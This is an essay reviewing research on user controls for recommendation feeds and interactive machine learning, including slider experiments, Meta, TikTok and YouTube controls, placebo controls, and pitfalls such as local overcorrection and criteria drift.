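Recognition also doesn't show whether the feed is good for the person. The re-ranked feeds contained more about the welfare of others than the ordinary ones did, but the researchers did not measure whether users' mood, knowledge or anything else improved. They worry that people could use the sliders to shut out every value they don't share. One remedy they suggest is to limit how far each slider can move a value's presence in a person's feed from what the rest of the population sees, though this would give users less control.

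### Feeling in control and getting better recommendations

Most other experiments have asked participants how they felt about the system, and many have also asked them to rate the items it recommended. The two answers often differ. A song rating is still an opinion, but it is based on listening to the song, so it measures the dial's effect better than a rating of the whole experience does.

TasteWeights recommends music based on the bands a user likes and the tastes of their friends, and shows the connections between them as a graph. *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, by Knijnenburg, Bostandjiev and colleagues, tested a version of it on 267 Facebook users. One group set a weight for each band they had liked, a second set a weight for each friend, and a third had no control. Half of each group then saw a plain list of 10 recommendations, and the other half saw the full graph.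 Everyone rated the 10 recommended artists out of five.

People who set weights reported understanding the system better. In the researchers' statistical model, greater understanding was associated with a stronger feeling of control, which was associated with a higher opinion of the recommendations and, in turn, more satisfaction. But average ratings of the artists differed little, at 3.27 without any control, 3.38 for people who weighted their friends and 3.15 for people who weighted bands.

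The graph could not affect which artists the system recommended, because the system had finished choosing before the graph appeared. People who saw it still felt more in control and thought better of the recommendations. They also said they already knew more of the artists. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that seeing a friend's name beside a band reminded people where they had heard it, so the graph may have helped them judge the recommendations more accurately. Whatever the reason, people's opinion of recommendations can improve when the recommendations have not changed. Feeling in control is even weaker evidence, since a placebo control, which has no effect on the system, may also make people feel in charge.

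The SetFusion study separated preference from ratings even more sharply. In *User-controllable Personalization*, Parra and Brusilovsky asked 40 people to find at least 15 relevant papers at an academic conference. Three sliders set the importance of a paper's popularity with other attendees, its similarity to papers the person had already chosen, and how often other researchers had cited its authors. A diagram showed which of the three methods had recommended each paper. Every participant also did the task for another year's conference, using a plain list with fixed weights.

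Afterwards, 36 of the 40 preferred the version with sliders and the other four liked both equally. But the papers they had picked with it received an average rating of 2.46 out of 5, compared with 2.48 for the papers they had picked from the plain list. People spent about 15 minutes with the sliders, and about 13 minutes with the plain list if they used it first or 8 minutes if they used it second. Yet only 17.5% said that the version with sliders took more work, and 60% said that the plain list did. The sliders may have felt like less work because they were more engaging, and one participant said that the controls made the search less boring.

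The sliders did score 0.08 higher on one measure of quality, mean average precision, which rises when relevant items sit nearer the top of a list. Parra and Brusilovsky caution that the comparison was unusual, because the plain version produced one list for each person while the sliders produced a new one after every adjustment. People who used the sliders more did not get better results than people who used them less. The equal ratings may also reflect an easy task, since participants were choosing 15 papers from at most 60 and some said they could simply read through the list.

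Other studies did find better recommendations. Parra and Brusilovsky summarise the original test of TasteWeights, in which people could watch the list change as they moved the sliders, and the lists were more useful to them after tuning. In *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load* (2017), Jin, Cardoso and Verbert had 90 Spotify users try three versions of a music recommender. The first let them sort the recommended songs, the second also let them choose which artists, songs and genres the system started from, and the third added weights. People tended to rate the songs from the third version highest.

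Dials may improve recommendations when people can see what each adjustment does, which could explain the mixed results. Participants using MovieLens and the original TasteWeights could see this, and their lists improved. In the Facebook experiment, Knijnenburg and colleagues deliberately had people set all their weights before seeing any recommendations, and the ratings barely changed. SetFusion doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since people could update the list as often as they liked. No study here has compared setting weights with and without seeing the recommendations while keeping everything else the same.

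### When people say that control made the difference

A recent experiment compared different kinds of control more directly. Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control*, worked with CourseMapper, an online learning platform that recommends videos. All 184 participants studied some course material and marked the concepts they did not understand, and the system used those concepts to find videos. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 46:

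- The basic group could do nothing more.
- The concepts group could add or remove concepts and use sliders to say how much each one mattered.
- The ranking group could choose the algorithm and use sliders to weight the factors that ordered the videos, such as views and likes.
- The list group could sort the finished list, save videos and mark them as helpful or unhelpful.

The ranking group's sliders are the closest of the four to a dial on a reward function, because they set the weights in the rule that scores each video.

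| Average answer | Basic | Concepts | Ranking | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 3.56 |
| Quality of the videos (out of 5) | 3.64 | 3.83 | 3.64 | 3.63 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.84 | 4.97 | 4.89 | 4.72 |
| People who said that control had affected their trust | 26 of 46 | 34 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 34 of 46 |

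The researchers compared five outcomes, the fifth being how transparent the system seemed. The groups differed significantly only in how much control people felt they had, and the only clear difference was between the concepts group and the list group. People with sliders over the ranking did not feel significantly more in control than people with no extra controls, and both groups gave the videos the same average score for quality.

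The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Most people in every group said control had affected their trust in the system, and many explained how. One wrote that choosing the settings felt better than relying on a hidden algorithm. If they were right, the groups with more control should have trusted the system more, but trust was almost the same in all four. The list group had the lowest average trust, even though 34 of its 46 members said control had affected it.

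This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, since people may have answered from a general theory that control makes a system trustworthy. Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that user control improves trust, satisfaction and perceived quality to varying extents. The written answers and the correlations between people's ratings support that view, but the ratings could correlate because someone who likes a system tends to rate it highly on everything. The random assignment provides stronger evidence, and it shows no clear effect on any of the three.

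The experiment could have missed a small effect. The concepts group had the highest average on all five measures, and a larger study might confirm some of those differences. The basic group also had some control, because its members had told the system what they did not understand, and 35 of the 46 said this gave them a sense of control. The experiment therefore compared some control with more control. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from users being able to tell the system what they need, and that extra controls add little.

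### How much control do people want?

Participants in the CourseMapper study were also keener to say what the recommendations should be about than to decide how a formula should weigh them, judging by the requests they made at the end. Among the people with only basic control, 33 of 46 wanted more, and most of them wanted to search for, add or remove concepts. About half of the ranking group also wanted more control, mainly ways to filter out unwanted videos and give feedback on the rest.

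The same preference appeared in music. In *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems*, Jin, Tintarev and Verbert (2018) randomly assigned 240 Spotify users to eight versions of a recommender, one for each combination of three controls. The controls were removing and reordering the recommended songs, choosing the artists and genres the system started from, and changing the weights. The most favourable single control was the most direct one, removing and reordering songs. Weights did best when users could also choose the starting artists and genres. That makes sense, since a weight can only change the balance among the material the system already has.

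Adjusting weights also takes more mental effort. In the 2017 Spotify study, participants completed a standard questionnaire on mental effort, scored from 0 to 100. Each of the three groups used a different algorithm. In one group, the average score was 31 when people could only sort songs, 46 when they could also choose the starting material, and 57 when they could adjust weights as well. Jin and colleagues report that most people preferred the simpler controls, even though the version with weights tended to recommend the best songs. People with a lot of experience of recommender systems were the most likely to adjust the weights.

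In the Twitter experiment, however, people who could move 19 sliders did not report significantly more effort than people who could move one. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured effort with only two questions, whose answers did not agree very closely, so they could have missed a moderate difference. In their comments, some participants limited to two or five sliders complained that it was hard to leave the others alone, while some with all 19 said there were too many to choose from.

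The best amount of control also depends on the person. Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen (2011), in *Each to His Own*, studied a system that recommends ways to save energy. According to Parra and Brusilovsky, people who knew the subject well were more satisfied with interfaces that gave them more control, while novices were more satisfied when there was little to adjust. In 2012, Hijikata, Kai and Nishida found preliminary signs of a similar split in music recommendation. Only people with a strong interest in music were consistently happier with more control, and this held even when the recommendations were less accurate.

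Knowledge does not always make a dial more satisfying, however. In the Facebook experiment, people who knew a lot about music felt less in control than others did, although they had a higher opinion of the recommendations. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that a whole band is too crude a unit for an expert, who may love one album and hate the next. The expert can't express that preference with a slider that covers both albums. A feed slider for "tolerance" could be too crude in the same way for someone who has thought hard about what the word means.

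Familiarity with the system also matters. In the SetFusion study, people who had used the conference website before adjusted the sliders 82% more often than newcomers did, and people who already trusted recommender systems also used the sliders more. Native English speakers made about half as many adjustments as everyone else, perhaps because they could skim the titles quickly and needed less help. Seven of the 40 participants never touched the sliders, even though the experiment was about controls.

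## Do the controls on real platforms get used, and do they work?

The people in those experiments had agreed to try the controls. On a real platform, users have to learn that a control exists, find it and decide it is worth the trouble, usually while doing something else. They also have to trust the company's description of what the control does, because they can't see the ranking formula.

### What the platforms offer

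Most of the recent controls come from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics its software has inferred they like, and lets them add or remove topics. Meta opened it to all American users of Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025. Social Media Today noted at the launch that tapping a topic brings up sample videos, so users can check what a label covers. Instagram extended the control to its main feed in June 2026 (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

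Threads, a network for short written posts, lets users change their feeds with requests in plain language. With Dear Algo, users publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want to see, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) dates Dear Algo to February 2026 and its successor, Your Algo, to 16 June. Your Algo keeps the request private and lets the user choose whether it lasts one, three or seven days.

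Facebook combined the two approaches in October 2026 in its version of Your Algorithm, which has an editable list of topics and a chatbot prompt where users can describe what they want. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post as "Interested" or "Not interested". The question is useful because the click is ambiguous, since a person who rejects a video of a politician's speech may dislike the politician, the topic or the account that posted it.

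Facebook also has an older pair of buttons, Show more and Show less. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) explains that they temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it.

TikTok's Manage Topics is the platform control most like the sliders in the experiments. It has a slider for each of more than ten broad categories, such as sport, dance and food, and in November 2025 TikTok added one for AI-generated videos.

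| Control | Type | What the user decides | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Topic list | Which topics to add or remove | How much each topic counts |
| Threads' Your Algo | Written request | What to ask for, and for how many days | How to interpret the request and how far to act on it |
| Facebook's Your Algorithm | Topic list and written request | Which topics to add or remove, and what to ask for | How to interpret the request, and how much each topic counts |
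| Facebook's Show more and Show less | Buttons | Which posts to mark | Which other posts are similar, and how far their scores move |
| TikTok's Manage Topics | Sliders | Whether to see more or less of each category | The categories, and what each slider position does |

Only TikTok's sliders let users say how much a topic should count. Meta's controls also change weights, but Meta decides how large the change is and how long it lasts. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a topic a user adds on Facebook gets extra weight for a limited period. In the Twitter experiment described earlier, users set the weights themselves, for attributes the researchers had chosen.

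Meta's arrangement may suit most people, if they are like the CourseMapper participants, who cared more about choosing topics than weights. But users who want calmer or better-informed posts on the same topics can't ask for them by choosing from a list of topics. They could ask in a written request, which would help if the system can act on it.

The time limit could also defeat some users' purposes. Suppose someone who mostly watches celebrity gossip wants to change the habit and adds astronomy to the list. Astronomy videos appear for a while, but once the extra weight is gone, the feed probably depends on clicks again, and the astronomy will fade if the person still clicked mostly on gossip. A permanent weight would keep astronomy in the feed regardless of clicks.

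### The control that users asked for

Many users want to see more posts from the accounts they follow. Bell pointed out in a headline that this was the one thing people could not ask for when Your Algorithm reached Instagram's main feed. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that Instagram's next experiments also did not address some of users' biggest requests.

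Meta does offer other ways to see those posts. Meta's *User Control* lists a feed of only followed accounts, newest first, a feed of the user's favourite accounts, and a tab on Facebook for friends. But each of these is a separate feed, so a user who wants two-thirds of the main feed to come from friends and the rest from strangers can't set that balance and has to switch between feeds.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a post in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts the user never decided to follow. He added that the apps would be significantly less important without this model. A dial for favoring followed accounts would therefore let users reduce the recommended posts that the business depends on. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies how platforms design their feeds,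 found that companies often judge employees by engagement, meaning how much people use the product. That gives staff a reason not to build such a dial, although there may be other reasons, such as a shortage of new posts from friends.

Developers outside the large companies have fewer such constraints. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see and change how it ranks posts. MySky's existence shows that such a feed is feasible, but not whether many people would bother to adjust it.

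### How many people use them?

Large platforms seldom say how many people use their controls. Meta (2022) hinted at the level of use in an engineering post about Show more and Show less. Its engineers had fewer examples to train their model on than they get from likes and other interactions, which produce billions.

More detailed figures come from MovieLens, the film recommendation site described earlier. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) followed 3,005 existing members who signed in to a new version of the site between November 2014 and March 2015. The site randomly assigned each member one of three algorithms. Two used the member's own ratings to predict which films they would like. The third, which the menu described as "non-personalized", relied on average ratings.

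Members saw a notice that the site now had several algorithms, with directions to the menu. The menu listed the algorithms under code names from role-playing games (the non-personalised one was the Peasant), each with a few words of description. It also offered a fourth algorithm, based on the groups of films a member preferred. Switching algorithms changed the recommendations at once.

The site assigned each of the 3,005 members an algorithm at random. Of these members, 748 (24.9%) switched at least once, and 539 (17.9%) ended the study with a different algorithm from the one they started with.

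Among people who switched, the starting algorithm made no measurable difference to the final choice, and most settled on one of the two personalised algorithms. The default determined what everyone else used, even when it was a poor choice. About 300 of the people who switched had started with the non-personalised algorithm. If the site assigned the three algorithms in equal numbers, roughly 70% of those who started with the non-personalised one never changed it.

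Some of them may have been content with it, and others may hardly have used the site. Among members who joined the study before March, 54.5% of those who never switched signed in again at least a week later, compared with 83.4% of those who switched. Ekstrand and colleagues caution that this does not prove the menu brought people back, because keen users may be more likely to try new features.

Most people who used the menu treated it as a one-time setup. Half made their first switch within ten minutes of arriving. Half switched no more than three times in all, and 63% did all their switching in a single session. One member made 7,296 switches, nearly two-thirds of all those the site recorded. A few such users could make a control look popular if a platform reported only its total number of uses.

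Settings that people choose once and leave can go out of date. Someone who turns up news during an election may still get extra news a year later. Requests that expire after a few days, like those on Threads, avoid this problem, but they require people to keep returning to a control that most would use only once. The MovieLens results suggest that the default will matter more than either approach.

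The share of people who try a control is probably lower on most commercial platforms than on MovieLens. The members in the study belonged to a site for people who like rating films, half had held their accounts for more than four and a half years, and all had seen the notice. By contrast, 44% of the 300 American adult YouTube users surveyed in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Of those who did, 83% said they had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations. Lack of awareness seems to be a bigger obstacle than lack of interest, at least for a control that takes one click.

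Results may differ for more elaborate settings. Harambam, Makhortykh and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, showed 21 Dutch news readers a prototype news site with sliders for topics and a choice of algorithms. Most valued having some influence over the recommendations, especially when it helped them pursue a goal of their own. But one said they wouldn't bother changing all those settings, because a news site already has headings and sections to scroll through.

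### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

When people do use a control, it may not do what its label suggests. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, published *Does This Button Work?*, a large test of YouTube's feedback buttons. About 22,700 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the videos YouTube recommended to them, more than 567 million in total.

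The extension also added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined what the button did. In four groups, it sent YouTube the same signal as one of YouTube's own controls, and in a fifth, it sent nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to those a volunteer had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of tens of thousands of pairs of videos, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgements to assess the rest.

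The fifth group was essential because recommendations change all the time. Someone who rejects a video may see fewer like it the next week only because their interests have changed, and would naturally credit the button. Comparing the other groups with the fifth removes the effect of such changes.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
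| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

People whose button sent "Not interested" still saw 89 unwanted videos for every 100 seen by people whose button did nothing. Blocking a channel worked best, perhaps because YouTube knows exactly which videos belong to a channel but has to guess what a person who clicks "Not interested" disliked. YouTube objected that it does not intend its controls to remove whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. That aim is reasonable, but few users would guess it from the button's wording.

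Liu, Wu and Resnick tested the same button with automated accounts and got a much better result. Each account watched many videos on one topic, which increased that topic's share of its home page, and then tried to remove the topic by repeating a single method. Clicking "Not interested" on unwanted videos on the home page worked best, removing 88% of them on average. None of the methods had much effect on the videos that YouTube recommends beside the one that is playing.

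The difference between 11% and 88% probably has several causes. The automated accounts clicked far more persistently than most people would, and their viewing histories were short and narrow, so YouTube had less evidence to weigh against the clicks. The two studies also defined an unwanted video differently, and YouTube may have changed its system between them. Together, the studies suggest that the button can work on the home page for people who keep pressing it, but that those who use it occasionally will notice little change.

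### Controls that only feel as if they work

Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Illusion of Control* that a company can't find out whether a control works by asking users if they are satisfied. They built a system that showed people a social media feed, and studied it through interviews and an online experiment. Some people had control settings that worked, others had settings that acted at random, and some had none.

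People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked, so the random settings acted as placebos.

Suppose a company surveys its users, and those without a slider rate their feed 6.0 out of 10 on average, while those with a new slider rate it 6.8. To learn how much of the 0.8-point difference comes from what the slider does, the company needs a third group whose slider does nothing. If that group also rates its feed 6.8, the whole improvement comes from having a slider on the screen. If it gives a rating of 6.2, most of the improvement comes from what the slider does. Surveying more people in the first two groups would not distinguish these cases.

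Complaints are not a reliable warning of a broken control either. In research by Vaccaro and colleagues, people often blamed themselves when the feed did not match their expectations, even when the settings were random. Users cannot tell a broken control from a wrong setting, and someone who thinks they chose the wrong setting has no reason to report a fault.

People can also make the opposite mistake and think a working control does nothing. In Mozilla's survey of its volunteers, about 39% of those who had used YouTube's controls felt the controls had not changed their recommendations at all, yet all four had some effect in the experiment. A person who still sees 89 of every 100 unwanted videos will understandably conclude that the button doesn't work.

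Researchers can test a control without relying on users' impressions of whether it works. They can compare a real button with one that does nothing, as Mozilla did, use automated accounts, as Liu, Wu and Resnick did, or ask people to pick out their own feed from an unlabelled pair, as in the Twitter experiment. A platform could run any of these tests more easily than an outsider, since it already holds the data. If it doesn't publish the results, users have to decide whether to trust it. One of the Dutch news readers told Harambam and colleagues that such controls would give only an "illusion of transparency and control" over a business built on collecting personal data.

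### The platforms teenagers use

Teenagers are among the heaviest users of these feeds. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the Annenberg School for Communication, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook) and identified nine common types. The school described the review in November 2026 in *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*.

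Moy found that most of the platforms offer some direct way to influence recommendations, but the options vary widely and are quite limited. A teenager who learns to manage one feed may find that another has no equivalent control. Moy also concluded that outsiders know little about how the platforms label content or how the controls change what people see. If a platform mislabels a video, removing the video's actual topic from a list won't remove the video. Moy's review was an inventory of the controls, so it does not show how many teenagers use them or whether they work.

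Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reports that researchers tested 86 child-safety features on those four platforms and found more than half of them broken, buried or missing. Safety features have a different purpose from feed controls, so the proportion may not be the same for both. But the result shows that a company's announcement of a feature is weak evidence that a teenager can find it, or that it works.

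## What happens when non-experts correct a machine-learning model?

Someone who clicks "Not interested" on YouTube sees neither why the video appeared nor what the click changed. Interactive machine learning can show people both. A person corrects a model in many short rounds, each with four steps:

1. The model shows its output and, in some versions, its reasons.
2. The person changes a label, a feature or a weight.
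3. The model updates.
4. The person looks at the new output and decides what to change next.

A feature is anything the model takes into account, such as whether a message contains a particular word.

Suppose an email program sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. Every word has a weight, positive if it suggests hockey and negative if it suggests baseball. The program adds up the weights of the words in a message and puts the message in the hockey folder if the total is above 0. It has put one hockey message in the baseball folder, and its explanation shows that "goal" has a weight of only 0.5.

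The user could move the message to the right folder, which gives the model a new labelled example. But if the message came from Bob, the model may learn to associate Bob's name with hockey. The user can instead specify the reason directly by raising the weight of "goal" to 1.5. The program then sorts the messages again, and the user checks the result.

Setting the weight of a word in a text classifier is much like setting the weight of an attribute in a reward function. Classifiers are easier to study, though, because each message has a known topic, such as hockey or baseball, so researchers can measure whether a correction made the model more accurate. They have no such reference for the right amount of warmth.

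### Showing people the model's reasons

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a program that explains its predictions and lets users correct it by editing the explanations, an approach called explanatory debugging. A chart shows bars for every word the program uses, and users can drag the bars and add or delete words. They can also undo any number of changes, because corrections can make predictions worse.

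The program weighs a word by how often it occurs in each folder's messages, and dragging a bar adds imaginary occurrences. If "goal" has appeared three times in hockey messages, a user might add six more. Those six would matter less as the real count grew into the hundreds, so the program increases the imaginary count in proportion. A user's correction therefore keeps its strength, unlike the temporary extra weight that Facebook gives to a topic a user adds.

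In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. It had learned from ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were unlabelled. Forty people used the full program, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages.

| Average result | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
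| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 score with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if most messages in a folder belong there and the program has found most of the messages that belong there.

With the short list, people using the full program got better results, and each of their actions improved the model about twice as much. They also understood it better, mainly because they noticed that it relied on some words with no obvious connection to either sport. But most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size, even though the full program's explanation showed it.

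When the model could use every word, the people who only labelled messages got better results because they had labelled almost four times as many. After the same number of actions, they never did better than the people using the full program. Adjusting word weights therefore improved a new model quickly, but the best model came from having many labels. The weights may also have distracted people from labelling, since three people using the full program labelled nothing.

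### Explanations without a way to respond

EluciDebug's users got explanations and word controls together, so the experiment could not show which helped. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, separated the two. They ran two experiments, each with 180 crowdworkers, on the same task of telling hockey emails from baseball emails. The model in the first experiment had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate, while the model in the second had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

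Every participant reviewed 20 predictions, and half also saw the three words that had most influenced each one. A third of all participants could not give feedback, a third could correct or confirm the label, and a third could name three words the model should use.

The model did not update while people worked, but the researchers told participants that it would learn from their feedback afterwards. Their ratings therefore reflect the experience of giving feedback, not whether the feedback improved the model. With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, probably because they exposed its poor reasoning. Being able to give feedback made people less frustrated and more trusting, although it changed nothing they saw. The random feed settings described earlier had a similar effect on satisfaction.

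People trusted the stronger model less when they had to name useful words without seeing an explanation than when they neither saw explanations nor gave feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it.

The researchers later applied each person's corrections to a copy of the model. They raised the weight of each word a participant had named by 20% for the sport the participant matched it with and lowered it by 20% for the other. This raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2%, while labels raised it to 83.6%. The stronger model had less room to improve and reached 95.8% with words and 95.1% with labels.

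Seeing explanations changed the value of people's corrections by less than 0.2 percentage points. People may not have needed the explanations, since anyone who knows the two sports can name useful words. Explanations could matter more when a model relies on things its users would not guess.

Many participants also misunderstood how the model learns. Of the 60 people in the first experiment who could not give feedback, 47% expected the model to do better on the next set of emails, and only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. People who expect a system to correct itself have less reason to adjust it.

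### Saying which mistakes matter more

A user may also care more about some mistakes than others. Suppose someone plays hockey but only reads about baseball, and would mind losing a hockey message five times as much as losing a baseball message. The program estimates that a new message has a 40% chance of being about hockey and a 60% chance of being about baseball. Multiplying the chance of each mistake by how much the user would mind it gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 for filing the message under baseball and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for filing it under hockey. So the message should go to the hockey folder, even though it is more likely to be about baseball.

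These costs are weights that express a preference, so they are closer to reward weights than word weights are. Their number also grows quickly with the number of folders. A program with six folders needs a 6-by-6 table of 36 costs, and changing one can affect messages in several folders.

*Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes ManiMatrix, a system that lets people avoid setting the costs themselves. It shows a grid of how many items from each category the model has put in each category. If the grid shows six hockey messages in the baseball folder, the user can click a down arrow on that number. The system then looks for costs that reduce the number to five while changing the rest of the grid as little as possible.

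Sixteen people tried both ManiMatrix and a version in which they typed the costs. All had worked on at least one machine-learning project, so they were not novices. With ManiMatrix, they took an average of 104 seconds per task and their results improved by 14.4%. When they typed the costs, they took 142 seconds and their results improved by 9.7%. Going from three categories to six slowed people down significantly only when they typed.

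Even people with relevant experience did better by indicating the result they wanted than by choosing the numbers that would produce it. This supports the recommendation by Hayes and colleagues to let people choose among outcomes. But the researchers told participants what to aim for, so the study does not show whether participants could have decided which mistakes mattered most. Participants also did not always know when to stop, and some finished with a worse result than one they had reached earlier.

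### How a sensible correction causes errors elsewhere

ManiMatrix shows the side effects of each change in the same grid. Most corrections have side effects that the user can't see. Suppose the user of the email program has 20 messages on screen, and three hockey messages are in the baseball folder. All three contain the word "goal", and their totals are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8.

The user raises the weight of "goal" from 0.5 to 1.5, which adds 1 to the score of every message that contains the word once. The three messages now score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so they move to the hockey folder. Nothing else on the screen changes, and the user reasonably concludes that the correction worked.

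But the change also adds 1 to the totals of messages that are not on the screen. Some are baseball messages with sentences such as "our goal is to reach the play-offs", and any with a total between −1 and 0 will now move to the wrong folder.

| Messages containing "goal" | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, on screen | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hockey, off screen | 30 | 26 | 30 |
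| Baseball, off screen | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| All | 63 | 56 | 51 |

The correction fixed seven messages and broke twelve, but the user saw only three of the fixes and none of the new errors. This is local overcorrection, in which the user judges a change by the few cases in view although it applies to all cases. If the user later finds one of the misplaced baseball messages and strengthens a baseball word to fix it, the same thing can happen in the other direction. A chatbot user who turns up warmth after three cold replies could make the same mistake, as can experts who adjust a reward function after watching a few failures. An interface could at least warn the user by showing how many other messages a change would move.

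Showing people an accuracy score may not prevent the problem. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to improve a model, trained on 400 film reviews, that classified reviews as positive or negative. Participants went through 56 of the model's most informative words and phrases one at a time, deciding whether to keep or delete each. Before each decision, they saw the model's F1 score with and without that word or phrase, calculated on another 100 reviews.

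The displayed score, which was based on only 100 reviews, rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on average. On another 2,500 reviews that the researchers had held back, the average score fell from 0.774 to 0.763. This fall was small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that editing usually does harm, but the displayed improvement was misleading. With only 100 reviews, a few could change the score noticeably. Participants could therefore raise it by making choices that happened to suit those reviews, which is called overfitting.

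In a related experiment with 100 crowdworkers, how positive or negative a word sounded influenced decisions about three times as much as the score did. The people with machine-learning knowledge weighed the two in much the same way. Some of the 25 participants ended up with a better model, but Wu and colleagues could not find anything those participants had done differently, and even their results rose and fell as they worked.

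### What the helpful corrections had in common

Corrections helped most when the model had seen few examples. Wu and colleagues also ran 97,200 simulated editing sessions, using several kinds of text, model and editing rule. Their results fit well with those of Smith-Renner and colleagues, although the two studies used different measures.

| Source of the corrections | Examples available to the model | Effect on other text |
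|---|---|---|
| Words named by crowdworkers | 16 | Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% |
| Words named by crowdworkers | 200 | Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.8% |
| Simulated editing | 500 | Better on average |
| Simulated editing | 1,000 | No reliable difference |
| Simulated editing | 5,000 | Worse on average |

People can help a text classifier when it has seen few examples. After ten messages, the training data may not include the word "puck", which any hockey fan would associate with hockey. After thousands of messages, the model's word counts are usually a better guide than a person's hunch. Raghavan, Madani and Jones found in *InterActive Feature Selection* that changing the weights of words could improve text classifiers considerably if someone could identify the most predictive words. People sorting hockey messages from baseball messages could often do this because the useful words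 were familiar.

The size of each change may matter too. The crowdworkers only named words, and the researchers fixed the adjustment at 20%, whereas participants in the film-review experiment had to keep a word or delete it entirely. Wu and colleagues suggest treating people's corrections as uncertain suggestions instead of commands. This would limit the damage from bad corrections but also weaken good ones, and Kulesza and colleagues warn that people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it.

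A modern chatbot has learned from far more text than any of these models, so its users are unlikely to make it better in general at recognizing which phrases sound warm. But they know how much warmth they want, which the chatbot can't learn from other people's text. The case for user control is therefore stronger for preferences than for how the model interprets its input.

### When people's standards change

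A message about hockey stays about hockey however many others the user reads, but people's idea of a good answer can change as they read more answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade a model's output, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are.

In one study, nine professionals who use language models at work built automatic checks for a model that picked out the names of people, organisations and other things in 100 tweets. They marked the model's answers as good or bad, and software chose checks that agreed with their marks.

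Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. Some noticed a new kind of mistake and wanted a new criterion for it. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said.

The two people who changed the proper-noun rule may have realised their standard was too strict, which would be a good reason to change a setting. They may instead have lowered it to fit what the model could do, which would make the model look better without improving it. Shankar and colleagues say participants reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, which leaves both possibilities open.

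Several participants changed their earlier grades. One twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. A system that learned from those marks would follow a standard the person no longer held.

More recent work has found the same pattern. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people with experience of automated evaluation used a language model to score items such as essays and job applications, and discovered their criteria gradually by looking at the results. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewing a chatbot's answers made their criteria more descriptive and disagreed with some of an automated judge's scores.

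Language models also make the effects of a correction harder to predict. In the email program, raising a word's weight by 1 changes each total by a known amount. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, the software turned each correction into a new prompt and the model scored everything again, including when one participant wanted to change only a few scores. Another participant expected a broad change, but it reached very few candidates. A third got a different spread of scores from the same prompt. When scores can change without any correction, users can't easily tell what their correction did. The researchers' system, Attune, therefore converts corrections into explicit constraints on the scores.

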